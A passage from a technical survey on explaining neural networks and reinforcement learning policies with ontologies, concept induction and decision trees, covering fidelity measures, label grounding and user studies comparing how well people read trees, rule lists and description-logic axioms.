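The researchers also trained new image classifiers to recognise the same concepts directly from the drawings. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few labelled examples, so the main networks had already partly extracted the concepts. Some concepts were concentrated in very few neurons. A mapping network for war trains improved from 97.2 to 99.3 per cent accuracy when its inputs were cut from 10,480 activations to 4.

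In the version of the braking network with two hidden units, those units compute max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), where x is speed and y is the gap. A mapping network that reads these units can detect "speed exceeds gap" perfectly, but it can detect "speed is above 0.5" with at most 75 per cent accuracy, because the hidden units keep only the difference between speed and gap. These two scores would give an engineer good evidence about what the network computes.

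Once the mapping networks have detected some concepts, a reasoner can combine them with the ontology's axioms to justify the classification. A justification is a minimal set of facts and axioms from which the network's output follows. For one type B train, it was:

```
LongTrain(image 1)                              detected
FreightTrain(image 1)                           detected
LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain     axiom
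TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain       axiom
```

The researchers looked for justifications for 1,000 images per network, each showing a train of the type that network recognises. They counted a justification as correct if the mapping networks had detected all its concepts correctly:

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
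| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These figures show that the justifications were usually true of the trains, but not that the networks reached their answers in the same way. The axioms restate the rules used to label the training data, and they would be the same for any network trained on the task. If the type B network mistook an empty train for type B, correct detections could not justify its answer, because that answer contradicts the ontology. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its result, and compare them to the reasons people come up with for a choice only after being asked.

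### Searching for a concept that fits

Mapping networks require someone to choose the concepts first. Concept induction instead searches an ontology for a class expression that separates two sets of examples. Given positive examples P, negative examples N and an ontology K, it looks for an expression E that K implies for every member of P and for no member of N. If no expression separates them perfectly, the search returns approximate ones, which researchers can rank by coverage:

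```
coverage(E) = (positives that E includes + negatives that E excludes) / (all examples)
```

Suppose P contains 100 typical states in which the braking network brakes, and N contains 100 in which it does not. If the ontology has the classes HighSpeed and ShortGap, each with a threshold of 0.5, then ShortGap includes about 75 of the states in P and excludes about 75 of those in N, so its coverage is about 0.75. HighSpeed, HighSpeed ⊓ ShortGap and HighSpeed ⊔ ShortGap also score about 0.75. These four expressions give a reader quite different ideas of when the car brakes, but their coverage is too similar to choose between them on that basis alone.

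Sarker and colleagues had the same difficulty in an early demonstration on six photographs, three of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones. They used SUMO, an ontology of about 25,000 general terms, and a program called DL-Learner, which returned ten expressions, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no floor". They treated the dataset's own scene labels as if a network had produced them, so the expressions explain differences between the photographs rather than the behavior of any real network.

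Later work applied concept induction to individual neurons. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) searches a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia for labels that fit neurons in an image classifier. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) argues that smaller, hand-picked lists rest on the unfounded assumption that a network uses the categories people select in advance, and that such a large vocabulary avoids it.

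Their 2024 experiment used a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, with 86 per cent accuracy. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer, photographs that activated the neuron were positive examples and those that did not were negative examples. People had already listed the objects in each photograph, though the network never saw these lists. The researchers linked each listed object to the Wikipedia class with exactly the same name.

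DL-Learner could not handle a hierarchy of this size, so the researchers used a faster program, ECII. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) explains that ECII considers only expressions of certain fixed forms, for example "contains a B that is not a D". ECII therefore cannot find a concept that needs a more complicated expression, even if the ontology contains every class the expression uses.

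Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi published a much larger test in November 2026, in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*. They studied four network designs trained on five sets of farm and plant images, and fed the networks small patches that were mostly background. Their ontology described measurable properties of each patch, such as the strength of its edges, instead of objects. Description logic classes cannot hold a continuous measurement directly, so the researchers divided each property's range into intervals and made each interval a class.

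For each neuron, the positive examples were patches that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation, and the negative examples were patches that produced some activation but at most 20 per cent of the maximum. The search used no patches in between. The researchers then tested the best expression on new patches. They accepted it if patches that fitted the expression produced significantly higher activation than those that didn't, and if the difference was at least medium, which by their measure meant that a fitting patch had to produce higher activation than a non-fitting one about two times in three.

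The study began with 105,000 pairings of a neuron with a family of properties. Most dropped out before this test because the search found no usable expression or too few patches fitted it. Of the 48,013 that reached the test, 27.4 per cent passed, or 12.5 per cent of the original total. For one family of shape measurements, every search that returned anything returned the class Thing, which contains everything that exists and so is a true but useless description of what a neuron responds to.

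The pass rate also fell with depth, from an average of 40 per cent in the middle layers to 12 per cent in the deepest layers studied. Overseers usually care most about the deepest layers because they are closest to the decision. The low rate there may mean that those neurons respond to something more complicated than texture and edges, in which case a vocabulary of objects might describe them better.

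### Class expressions as surrogates

A class expression can also predict a network's output directly, so its fidelity can be measured like a decision tree's. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) does this for a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as accounts linked by payments. Each type of node becomes a class and each type of link a role, so the ontology's vocabulary matches the network's input exactly.

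The test used an artificial graph with nodes of types A, B, C and D. Some nodes formed house shapes, with an A at the roof, two Bs below it and two Cs at the base. The network learned to tell whether a B node belonged to a house, with about 97 per cent accuracy. The explanation method starts with 10,000 short expressions, adds a random condition to each, keeps the best 10,000 and repeats this ten times.

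The results depended on what "best" meant. When the researchers chose expressions by fidelity, the top one matched the network on 97 per cent of test cases:

```
B ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.C ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.B))
```

It describes a B linked to an A and to a C. That C is linked to a C and to a B that is linked to a B. This fits the house. The shortest correct description of a house had a fidelity of only 93 per cent.

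The alternative was to generate graphs that satisfied each expression and choose the expression whose graphs the network scored highest. The expressions chosen this way had a fidelity of about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, because half of the B nodes belong to houses. But they exposed a fault that the high-fidelity expressions did not. The network gave its highest scores to graphs that contained no house, and removing links between Bs and Ds, which never occur in a house, cut one score from 12.52 to 5.87. An overseer would want both kinds of expression, since the high-fidelity ones describe the network on typical graphs and the others show how it can go wrong on unusual ones.

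The study used the logic EL, which cannot express "or", "not" or "at least two". Suppose a network flags any account that sends money to at least two business or personal accounts that pay a known criminal. An EL expression can require one business account and one personal account, but it would then miss an account that sends money to two such business accounts. Köhler and Heindorf propose that future work use ALCQ, which can state the rule exactly.

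### Rules learned from an agent's behaviour

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) explains policies by describing each state with predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of it, and learning rules that connect these predicates to actions. The predicates provide the explanation's vocabulary, as an ontology would, but they are not a full ontology because the paper gives no hierarchy or axioms relating them.

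One of the agents drives a car through a road junction and can slow down, speed up or keep its speed. The method works as follows:

1. Record the states the agent visits and the action it takes in each.
2. Translate each state into predicates, such as "vehicle 3 is in the same lane" or "vehicle 3 is closer than 20".
3. Turn each record into an example in which the rules should produce the agent's action and no other.
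4. Use a program called ILASP to find the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

The resulting rules show that the agent sets its speed mainly by its distance from vehicles crossing the junction, and speeds up only when nothing is in the way. The rules rarely include whether another vehicle is in the same lane.

A second task has two agents collecting shelves in a simulated warehouse. One of the learned rules is:

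```
forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).
```

The action comes before the symbol ":-" and its conditions come after. Under this rule, the agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. The rule is readable and can include a numerical threshold, which plain ALC cannot express.

To measure how well the rules describe the agent, the researchers use the activation rate:

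```
activation rate of action a =
    (times the agent took a and the rules also gave a) / (times the agent took a)
```

In the warehouse, the activation rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end, so most of the trained agents' actions still did not follow from the rules. The rules for loading a shelf were much more reliable than those for moving, and remained so in larger warehouses. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to describe because an agent can substitute one for another, such as three left turns for one right turn. Another reason may be that the vocabulary does not include the direction the agent is facing. Unless "north" means straight ahead, no rule can reliably specify when moving forward brings the agent closer to a shelf.

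The activation rate is also easier to score well on than fidelity, because it does not fall when rules give extra actions. A rule that made the braking car brake in every state would have an activation rate of 100 per cent for braking, but a fidelity of 50 per cent. ILASP's training examples discourage such rules, but a reader cannot tell from the activation rate alone whether ILASP avoided them.

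Rare actions can disappear from the rules. In a third task, where an agent tries to reach a target that two others defend, the activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero once the agent rarely moved in those directions. An overseer may most need an explanation for a rare action, such as an emergency stop.

### Does an ontology capture reality fully?

These results don't support the idea that an ontology captures everything about a network. Whether it captures everything about its domain depends partly on what an ontology is supposed to do.

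On the realist view that Smith and Ceusters defend, an ontology's terms should refer to kinds of things that exist regardless of what anyone believes about them. An ontology can therefore be wrong, but one without errors can still be incomplete. For example, an ontology can correctly classify every lorry as a vehicle and still omit brakes, ice and pedestrians.

Gruber defines an ontology as a specification of a conceptualisation, which is a simplified picture of the world that somebody chooses for a purpose. *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (Ghidalia, Bertaux and colleagues, 2024), a review of 128 studies, uses a later version of this definition that requires the conceptualisation to be shared. An ontology could be complete in the sense that it includes everything its users agreed to include, yet still leave out something a network has learned to use, such as the colour of vehicles.

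Sarker and colleagues used DL-Learner to find what distinguished warehouses from workrooms. The resulting explanation was that warehouses contain neither furniture nor industrial supplies. The warehouses did contain shelves, but the SUMO ontology does not classify a shelf as furniture. A realist can ask whether this classification is mistaken, while on Gruber's view it is a design choice. On either view, a reader who thinks of shelves as furniture would misunderstand the explanation.

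"Complete" also has a technical meaning in logic that is easy to confuse with the everyday one. A reasoner is complete if it can derive everything that follows from the axioms. A complete reasoner could derive everything the small braking ontology implies about vehicles and obstacles, but it couldn't derive when the car brakes, because the ontology's axioms don't determine that.

### What the braking ontology loses

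Without an axiom about braking, the braking ontology conveys none of the 1 bit of information in the network's decision, however many facts about cars it contains. Axioms about braking help only as far as the vocabulary allows, because an explanation must treat two states alike if its vocabulary describes them in the same way. Suppose the ontology divides speed and gap into five equal intervals each, which creates 25 combinations. In 20 of them, the network either always brakes or never does. In the other five, which lie along the diagonal, it brakes in half of the states. Any axioms written in this vocabulary will be wrong for at least half of the states in these five combinations, or 10 per cent of all states.

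| What the ontology contains | Highest possible fidelity | Information conveyed (of 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact about cars, but no axiom about braking | no score | 0 |
| Axioms using one threshold on the gap, at 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Axioms using five intervals each for speed and gap | 90% | 0.80 |
| An axiom that compares speed with the gap | 100% | 1 |

A decision tree with five vertical strips has a fidelity of 95 per cent, higher than the five-interval ontology's, because its thresholds on the gap can be chosen to fit the network best. The ontology's author fixed the intervals before looking at the network.

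Missing concepts can cause larger losses. In the junction task, the agent receives every vehicle's position, velocity and heading, but the predicates that Veronese and colleagues defined use only positions. A stationary lorry and one approaching at full speed satisfy the same predicates if they are in the same place. The activation rate was lowest for keeping a constant speed, which the researchers attribute to the difference between keeping a low speed and keeping a high one. The rules can't express that difference because no predicate includes speed.

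A concept can also be in the ontology but missing from the data. Sarker and colleagues found that the expression "contains a sentient agent" separated pictures of markets from pictures of warehouses and workrooms. One warehouse picture showed a man driving a forklift, but the expression still worked because he was missing from that picture's list of objects.

When mapping networks supply the facts, their errors accumulate. In the type B train network, the detectors for long trains and freight trains were 97.0 and 94.9 per cent accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be right about 92 per cent of the time, and a justification that used more concepts would be even less reliable. The reasoner cannot correct these errors, because it treats every detected fact as certain.

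Ordinary description logic also can't express how likely an action is. An axiom can put a state in the class BrakingVehicle or leave it out, but, like a tree with one action per leaf, it can't record whether the network brakes there with probability 0.95 or 0.55. An author could create a class called BrakesWithProbabilityAbove0.9, but the reasoner would treat this as an arbitrary name. It could not infer that everything in that class also brakes with probability above 0.5 unless the author added an axiom to that effect. Probabilistic extensions of description logic exist, but none of the studies described above uses one.

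### Who ensures that the labels are right?

A reasoner doesn't use the meanings of names. If someone replaced Vehicle with C17 and hasGap with R4 throughout the braking ontology, the reasoner would draw the same inferences under the new names. The axioms limit how C17 can relate to other classes, but nothing in them connects C17 to actual vehicles. People make that connection when they read the label "Vehicle", and they may be wrong.

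This problem is known as grounding, and it is a reason to doubt the common belief that logical models are easier to interpret than neural networks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an online forum post, calls that belief wrong. Its example is a well-known diagram in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand because it matches what readers already know about rain and pavements. They would have much more trouble with a diagram of the same shape whose labels were missing or wrong.

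One reply is that people who build a model by hand decide what each symbol stands for and can define how to calculate it from the input. For the junction predicates, for example, a short piece of code that anyone can check determines from the coordinates whether two vehicles are in the same lane. But variables in ordinary programs often come to mean something other than what their names suggest, which is a common source of bugs. Building a model by hand is also impractical for tasks as complicated as those neural networks perform. If a computer generates the symbols or their links to the data instead, somebody has to test whether the labels fit.

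The methods above differ in how easy that test is to run. A decision tree for the braking car tests the network's own inputs, so its reader has to trust only that the sensors measure speed and gap. The 2024 study by Dalal and colleagues links a photograph to the ontology by an exact match between two words, which cannot distinguish a construction crane from the bird. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite checked their mapping networks by covering parts of each drawing with a grey square and seeing when the output changed. In 94 per cent of the images, the change made sense for the concept. For example, covering the only passenger car made the passenger-car detector's output fall.

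A label can be wrong even when its detector has good average accuracy. In the braking network, the best possible detector for "speed is above 0.5" reports high speed exactly when speed exceeds the gap, because the hidden units carry no other useful information. It is right in 75 per cent of states, and its output matches the network's braking in all of them. An engineer who trusted the label would conclude that the car brakes whenever it is going fast. To find the mistake, the engineer would have to test a state where speed is above 0.5 or above the gap, but not both. At a speed of 0.7 with a gap of 0.9, for example, the car is going fast but the detector reports that it is not.

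## Which can people read, a tree or an ontology?

People read small decision trees accurately with brief instruction, but they often misread even a single ontology axiom written in description logic. These results come from separate experiments with different participants and questions, so they don't show which form would better help someone understand a particular network.

### What comprehension tests measure

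A comprehension test asks people questions that they can answer from the explanation, and records how many they get right and how long they take. For the two-leaf braking tree, a researcher could ask people to predict whether the car brakes at a speed of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4, to judge the statement "the car never brakes when the gap is above 0.5", or to find a change that would make a braking car stop braking. The correct answer to the first question is that the car brakes, because the tree predicts braking, even though the network does not brake in that state. A perfect score therefore shows that someone understands the tree, but not that the tree matches the network.

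In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked people four kinds of question about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and fish. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people answered the questions in the first task, and 52 of them completed the others.

| Task | Example | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Which class does this animal belong to? | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
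| Validate | Does the tree agree that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe? | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Explain | What would have to change for the tree to call this fish an amphibian? | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Discover | Which property is rare among mammals? | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

People did worst on the discover task, which required them to scan the whole tree for an unusual property. To classify an animal, they only had to follow one path. An overseer who wants to know how a policy behaves in general also has to read the whole tree, so the high score for single predictions probably overstates how well the overseer would do.

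Even that high score may partly reflect what people already knew. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues describe an example from an earlier version of the survey, in which the animal has hair, gives milk and has four legs. Anyone could answer "mammal" without looking at the tree. The researchers chose animals because everyone knows about them, which kept differences in background knowledge from affecting the results. But this also means the test can't fully separate reading the tree from already knowing the answer.

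### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

Researchers can also ask people how easy an explanation is to understand. This is quicker than testing them, but a rating measures only how well people think they have understood, so someone who misreads a tree without noticing may still rate it as easy.

In the discover task, data-mining experts and students gave the questions similar difficulty ratings, but the experts answered 89 per cent correctly and the students 64 per cent, a difference the ratings mostly did not reflect.

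Across all the questions, people took longer on the ones they rated as harder, which Piltaver and colleagues treat as a sign that both measures work. But the two measures were not fully independent, because the earlier version of the survey defined "very easy" partly as answering in less than five seconds, so people who followed the definition were reporting their own speed. The highest rating for a whole tree meant that a person could easily remember it and explain it to someone else without looking at it, but nobody had to demonstrate this.

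Familiarity also affects ratings. People in the 2016 survey preferred the drawing style they had used throughout to two alternatives, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably biased the comparison. Trust ratings are even weaker evidence, because the misleading bail explanation described earlier made experts far more willing to trust the classifier.

### What makes a small tree easier to read

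For questions about a single case, how far down the tree people had to go mattered most. A question's depth is the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer it. In the classify task, people took significantly longer on deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons between otherwise similar questions. The number of leaves in the rest of the tree mattered less, and not at all when the answer was near the root.

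When people rated whole trees, by contrast, a tree's average difficulty rating correlated more strongly with its number of leaves (0.97) than with its depth (0.57). More than 90 per cent of people found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. These results fit the earlier distinction between following one path and taking in all the leaves.

Neither factor had a statistically significant effect on how many answers were correct, though Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees. Two of their other findings matter for ontologies too. Statements containing a negation were slower and harder to check, and negation had a larger effect than adding leaves or depth. People also rated trees with meaningful names as clearly more comprehensible than otherwise identical trees with meaningless ones.

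Even a small tree may not be the easiest form to read. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with rules and with decision tables, in which each case matches exactly one row. Business students new to all these formats used them to classify cases, check statements, and judge whether two models were equivalent, and they did best with the tables.

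Rule lists did worse than trees in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017). A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, so each line applies only when none of the earlier ones do. In the study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning received a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list, each explaining a model that predicts diabetes risk.

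The students answered significantly more questions correctly with the tree, despite its size. When asked which parts of the explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91 per cent answered correctly with the tree and 65 per cent with the rule list. A reader can see in a tree which branch a group of patients follows, but has to work this out from the order of the lines in a rule list.

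The students also read a 15-node tree for a policy that balances a pole on a cart. One question was whether the action depended on the cart's position. In theory it should not, but the tree showed that it did. The researchers suggest that training episodes always began from similar positions, so the policy could use position as a stand-in for speed, and might fail if the cart started elsewhere. Revealing a dependence like this is close to what an overseer needs from a global explanation. On the questions about this policy, the tree had no significant advantage over a decision set, an unordered collection of rules.

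Unlike the other studies of trees, Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the answers people should have read from each explanation were true of the original model. For the diabetes model, all four of the answers they could check were true when read from the tree, and three of four when read from the rule list. Four questions are too few to estimate fidelity, but the check connects what readers understand to what the model does.

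### Following a tree without understanding it

The human study in *ReShap* (2026) tested a tree extracted from a neural network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty people received feature values for four game states and used the tree to work out the action in each. The researchers recorded the participants' answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. *ReShap* concludes that its method preserves human comprehension and trust.

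The design gives only limited support for that conclusion. Participants read only one kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with another. The tree also tests 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen, and none of them has a known meaning. In the paper's own example, a reader checks in turn whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. A reader can follow these steps correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

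The tree in the paper stops at depth three so that people can read it, but the reported fidelity and return are for the full tree. Even a reader who fully understands the short tree can't tell from those scores how well it describes the network. The published questions also don't match the published tree. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree begins with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81. Participants may have seen a different version.

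Predicting a policy's actions correctly is therefore necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. The braking staircase with 50 leaves has this weakness too, even though its features are meaningful. A reader could predict braking in any state with about six comparisons and never notice that the 49 tests together approximate the rule "speed exceeds gap".

### Replacing readers with measurements

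Studies with people are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measurements that need no participants. It uses the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

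For a fair comparison, every policy is first "unfolded", or rewritten as a plain Python program that does one calculation after another, without loops or operations on whole arrays. Without unfolding, policies of the same type took almost the same time to run however many parameters they had, because efficient library code hid the differences.

They applied the method to roughly 40,000 policies, including ordinary trees, oblique trees, weighted sums and small neural networks. Trees were easier to read than networks by the first measure, but by the second, networks could be easier than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best on both. A small network offered the best balance between readability and return in Lunar Lander, while a tree did in Pong.

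A rough count shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose a policy receives eight features and chooses among four actions. One version is a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, and the other is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units:

| | To work out one action | To read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10 comparisons | 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves |
| Network | 448 multiplications, plus additions | 484 weights and constants |

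A reader skips nearly all of the tree when working out one action, but the whole tree is longer than the network because the network's decisions share weights.

These measurements are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but in some respects they are poor substitutes for human readers. A computer can multiply two decimals almost as quickly as it can compare them, but most people can't. Shortening the name "gap" to "g" makes a program smaller but not clearer. Kohler and colleagues support the measurements by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to read than equations, but they did not test the measurements on new readers.

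### Are large trees any easier to read than networks?

Zachary Lipton, whose definition of readability Kohler and colleagues adopt, argues that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. Nobody can keep a thousand tests in mind. If only small trees are readable and only large ones match a complicated network, the usual argument for trees as global explanations fails for such networks.

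The objection holds for reading a whole policy, but a reader can still learn from part of a large tree. A single branch, such as everything below "the gap is under 0.1", shows what the tree predicts throughout that region. No comparable part of a network's weights means anything by itself. An overseer concerned about a particular danger may need to read only the branch that covers it.

The evidence that people understand trees comes from user studies of trees much smaller than those engineers extract for difficult tasks. The largest tree in the studies has 31 nodes, whereas VIPER's trees for Atari Pong and the running robot have hundreds or thousands. The studies therefore can't show how quickly understanding declines as trees grow.

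### Reading a single axiom

In *Visual Logics Help People*, Alharbi, Howse and colleagues (2017) tested whether students could understand one axiom at a time. They divided 90 students into three groups of 30, trained each group in one notation, and asked 18 multiple-choice questions. The questions were about mythical creatures, so students couldn't answer them from general knowledge.

One group read description logic symbols. Another read Manchester syntax, which replaces the symbols with English keywords, as in "Dwarf SubClassOf scares only Small". The third read concept diagrams, which show classes as closed curves and relations as arrows between them. A curve inside another means that every member of the inner class also belongs to the outer one.

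Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have produced errors 75 per cent of the time. The actual error rates were:

| Example of the meaning | Description logic | Manchester syntax | Concept diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sea elves are wild and aquatic | 22% | 30% | 7% |
| No goblin is tall or friendly | 23% | 16% | 7% |
| Dwarfs scare only things that are small and weak | 42% | 39% | 1% |
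| Happy fairies love at least one song | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| Only huge trolls frighten things | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| Things follow only mountain dwarfs | 41% | 23% | 1% |
| All questions | 34% | 27% | 8% |

People misunderstood even the simplest kind of axiom, "every C is a D", in more than a fifth of answers with either written notation. In many of the other mistakes, they confused "only" with "at least one". The description logic group read "only" as "at least one" in 20 of 90 answers and made the opposite mistake in 18 of 90. This confusion could be serious for a driving policy. Suppose an axiom means that the car brakes if at least one obstacle is close. Someone who thinks every obstacle must be close would expect the car to carry on when a pedestrian is near and a lorry is far away.

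An earlier paper, *The Usability of Description Logics* (Warren et al., 2014), supports this. It found that people kept certain misconceptions despite training, and a third of its participants commented on the value of drawing a diagram.

Students misread axioms about a third of the time when they were written as symbols, but made few errors when the same axioms were drawn as concept diagrams. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the notation rather than the content of ontologies. But concept diagrams are a specialised notation, and this result doesn't show that the more familiar diagrams of boxes and arrows work equally well.

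### Reading several axioms together

To follow a justification, a person has to combine several axioms. Hou, Chapman and Blake (2016), in *Antipattern Comprehension*, tested whether people could find contradictions in sets of axioms like this one:

```
SuperSenses ⊑ MultiPower
MultiPower ⊑ Female
Female ⊑ Hero
Hero ⊓ MultiPower ⊑ ⊥
```

The symbol ⊥ stands for the class with no members, so the last line means nothing is both a Hero and a MultiPower. But the second and third lines imply every MultiPower is a Hero. So nothing can be a MultiPower, and nothing can have SuperSenses either. Each step is easy, but a reader has to notice which lines to combine.

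The study involved 63 students who had never worked with ontologies. One group read the axioms as text from Protégé, a widely used ontology editor. Another saw a separate concept diagram for each axiom, and the third saw one merged diagram. In each of 14 tasks, the students ticked every class or relation that could not have any members, or "none of the above" if the axioms were consistent.

| Form | Wrong responses | Ticked boxes that were wrong | Mean time per task |
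|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 34.8% | 67.8% | 65.6 s |
| Separate diagrams | 31.5% | 65.1% | 71.5 s |
| Merged diagram | 26.6% | 52.8% | 54.5 s |

The overall error rates look moderate because they include the many boxes that people correctly left blank. When people using text ticked a box to report a problem, they were wrong about two thirds of the time. People using merged diagrams did better, but more than half of the boxes they ticked were still wrong. On questions about relations, as opposed to classes, no group did better than guessing.

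These participants were beginners, and experts would presumably do better. But Hou and colleagues, citing Horridge and colleagues among others, describe justifications as difficult even for experienced ontology engineers. The justifications for the toy-train networks described earlier are easier, since they mostly combine two detected facts with a definition. A justification for a complicated policy could be much longer.

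### When diagrams become cluttered

Merging diagrams removes the need to combine axioms mentally, but it puts more into one picture. Two of the more complicated merged diagrams in the superhero study led to more errors than the corresponding separate diagrams. The paper offers clutter only as a possible explanation, because the study was not designed to test it.

In *Evaluating the impact of clutter in Euler diagrams*, Alqadah, Stapleton and colleagues tested how clutter affects people's use of Euler diagrams, the arrangements of overlapping curves on which concept diagrams are based. People worked with diagrams at three levels of clutter, and they were significantly slower and made more errors as clutter increased. Within a diagram, however, they made the most errors in regions of medium clutter. *Measuring perceived clutter in concept diagrams* compares five possible clutter scores with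 people's own rankings. Such a score could eventually help a designer decide when to split a diagram.

Real ontologies are far larger than any of these diagrams. SUMO has about 25,000 terms, and reading them all once at ten seconds each would take about 69 hours. A person can follow one justification without reading the whole ontology, just as they can follow one path without reading the whole tree. But each justification is a local explanation, so a person who reads only justifications has as much difficulty understanding the whole policy as the reader of a large tree.

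### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave people a tree and an ontology of the same network. The user study of Trepan Reloaded comes closest, but it compared trees with other trees. The scores of 97.6 per cent for classifying animals and 66 per cent for reading description logic don't show that trees are easier to read, because the tasks were different. People classified animals by following a path through familiar facts, while in the description logic task they had to identify the meaning of a general statement about imaginary creatures.

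A direct experiment would need an ontology with axioms that specify actions. Researchers could randomly assign people without training in logic to four groups. One would read a tree, and another would read the same tree rewritten as axioms, so any difference between these two groups would come from the notation. A third would read an ontology with its own concepts and rules for the same network. The fourth would receive no explanation, which would show how many answers people could get right by guessing.

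All four groups should predict what the network does, including in states where an explanation is wrong. Scoring their answers against the network would combine fidelity and comprehensibility in a single result. With two possible actions, the chance of a correct prediction is:

```
P(correct) = r × f + (1 − r) × (1 − f)
```

Here f is the explanation's fidelity and r is the share of states in which people read the explanation correctly. The second term covers cases where a misreading cancels an error in the explanation. The formula assumes that people are equally likely to misread the explanation whether it is right or wrong.

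Suppose people read the eight-leaf braking tree correctly 97 per cent of the time. Its fidelity is 93.75 per cent, so they would predict the network correctly about 91 per cent of the time. If they read a perfectly accurate axiom correctly only 80 per cent of the time, they would do worse with it than with this tree. They would still do better than with the two-leaf tree, which limits even a perfect reader to 75 per cent.

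The experiment should also ask about the whole policy, such as whether the car ever fails to brake when the gap is below 0.1. Participants should state how confident they are in their answers, so that the researchers can find mistakes they don't notice. In a second round, the ontology groups could use a reasoner, because automated reasoning is one of the main purposes of description logic. The tree group would then need a program that searches the leaves, so that the experiment still compares explanations rather than tools.

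## Does building the tree from ontology concepts help?

Trepan Reloaded, the best-studied method of this kind, uses an ontology to influence which of a network's features a decision tree tests. In its original user study, people answered more questions correctly with these trees than with trees from the older Trepan algorithm. A larger repeat of the study mostly failed to reproduce the improvement. An engineer can also use an ontology to give the tree a new concept to test. This can remove all of the loss if somebody can define the right concept.

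### How Trepan Reloaded chooses its tests

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, start from the hypothesis that people understand general concepts more easily than specific ones. Trepan Reloaded therefore extracts a tree in the same way as Trepan, but prefers features that correspond to general concepts in an ontology. It measures how specific a feature X is by its information content:

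```
IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)
```

The concepts under X include X itself and the empty concept ⊥. The more concepts X has under it, the closer its information content is to 0. The algorithm then adjusts the information gain of each feature:

```
adjusted gain(X) = (1 − IC(X)) × gain(X)   if IC(X) is between 0 and 1
adjusted gain(X) = 0                       otherwise
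```

A feature missing from the ontology has an information content of 0 by definition, so its adjusted gain is also 0, however informative it is about the network's decisions.

The paper's example is a small ontology for loan applications, in which Confalonieri and colleagues count 13 concepts. The most general, Entity, has 12 concepts under it. LoanApplicant has two, itself and ⊥:

```
IC(Entity)        = 1 − log 12 / log 13 = 0.03
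IC(LoanApplicant) = 1 − log 2 / log 13  = 0.73
```

The paper gives 0.04 for Entity, which seems to be a small arithmetic error. A test on Entity would keep 97 per cent of its gain, while a test on LoanApplicant would keep only 27 per cent.

Neither test would be useful in a real tree, because everyone who applies for a loan is both an entity and a loan applicant. Gender, a more realistic case, has four concepts under it (Gender, Male, Female and ⊥), so it keeps 54 per cent of its gain. A feature with only itself and ⊥ under it keeps half that share, so it needs more than twice Gender's original gain to be chosen ahead of it. This factor of two would be the same in a larger ontology, because the total number of concepts cancels out.

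This preference depends on how the ontology is written, so rewriting the ontology could change the tree even if the network stayed the same. If the author records marriage as a single property, isMarried, with nothing under it, it gets half the weight of Gender. If the author instead creates a MaritalStatus concept with Married and Unmarried under it, the two features get equal weight.

### The missing credit history

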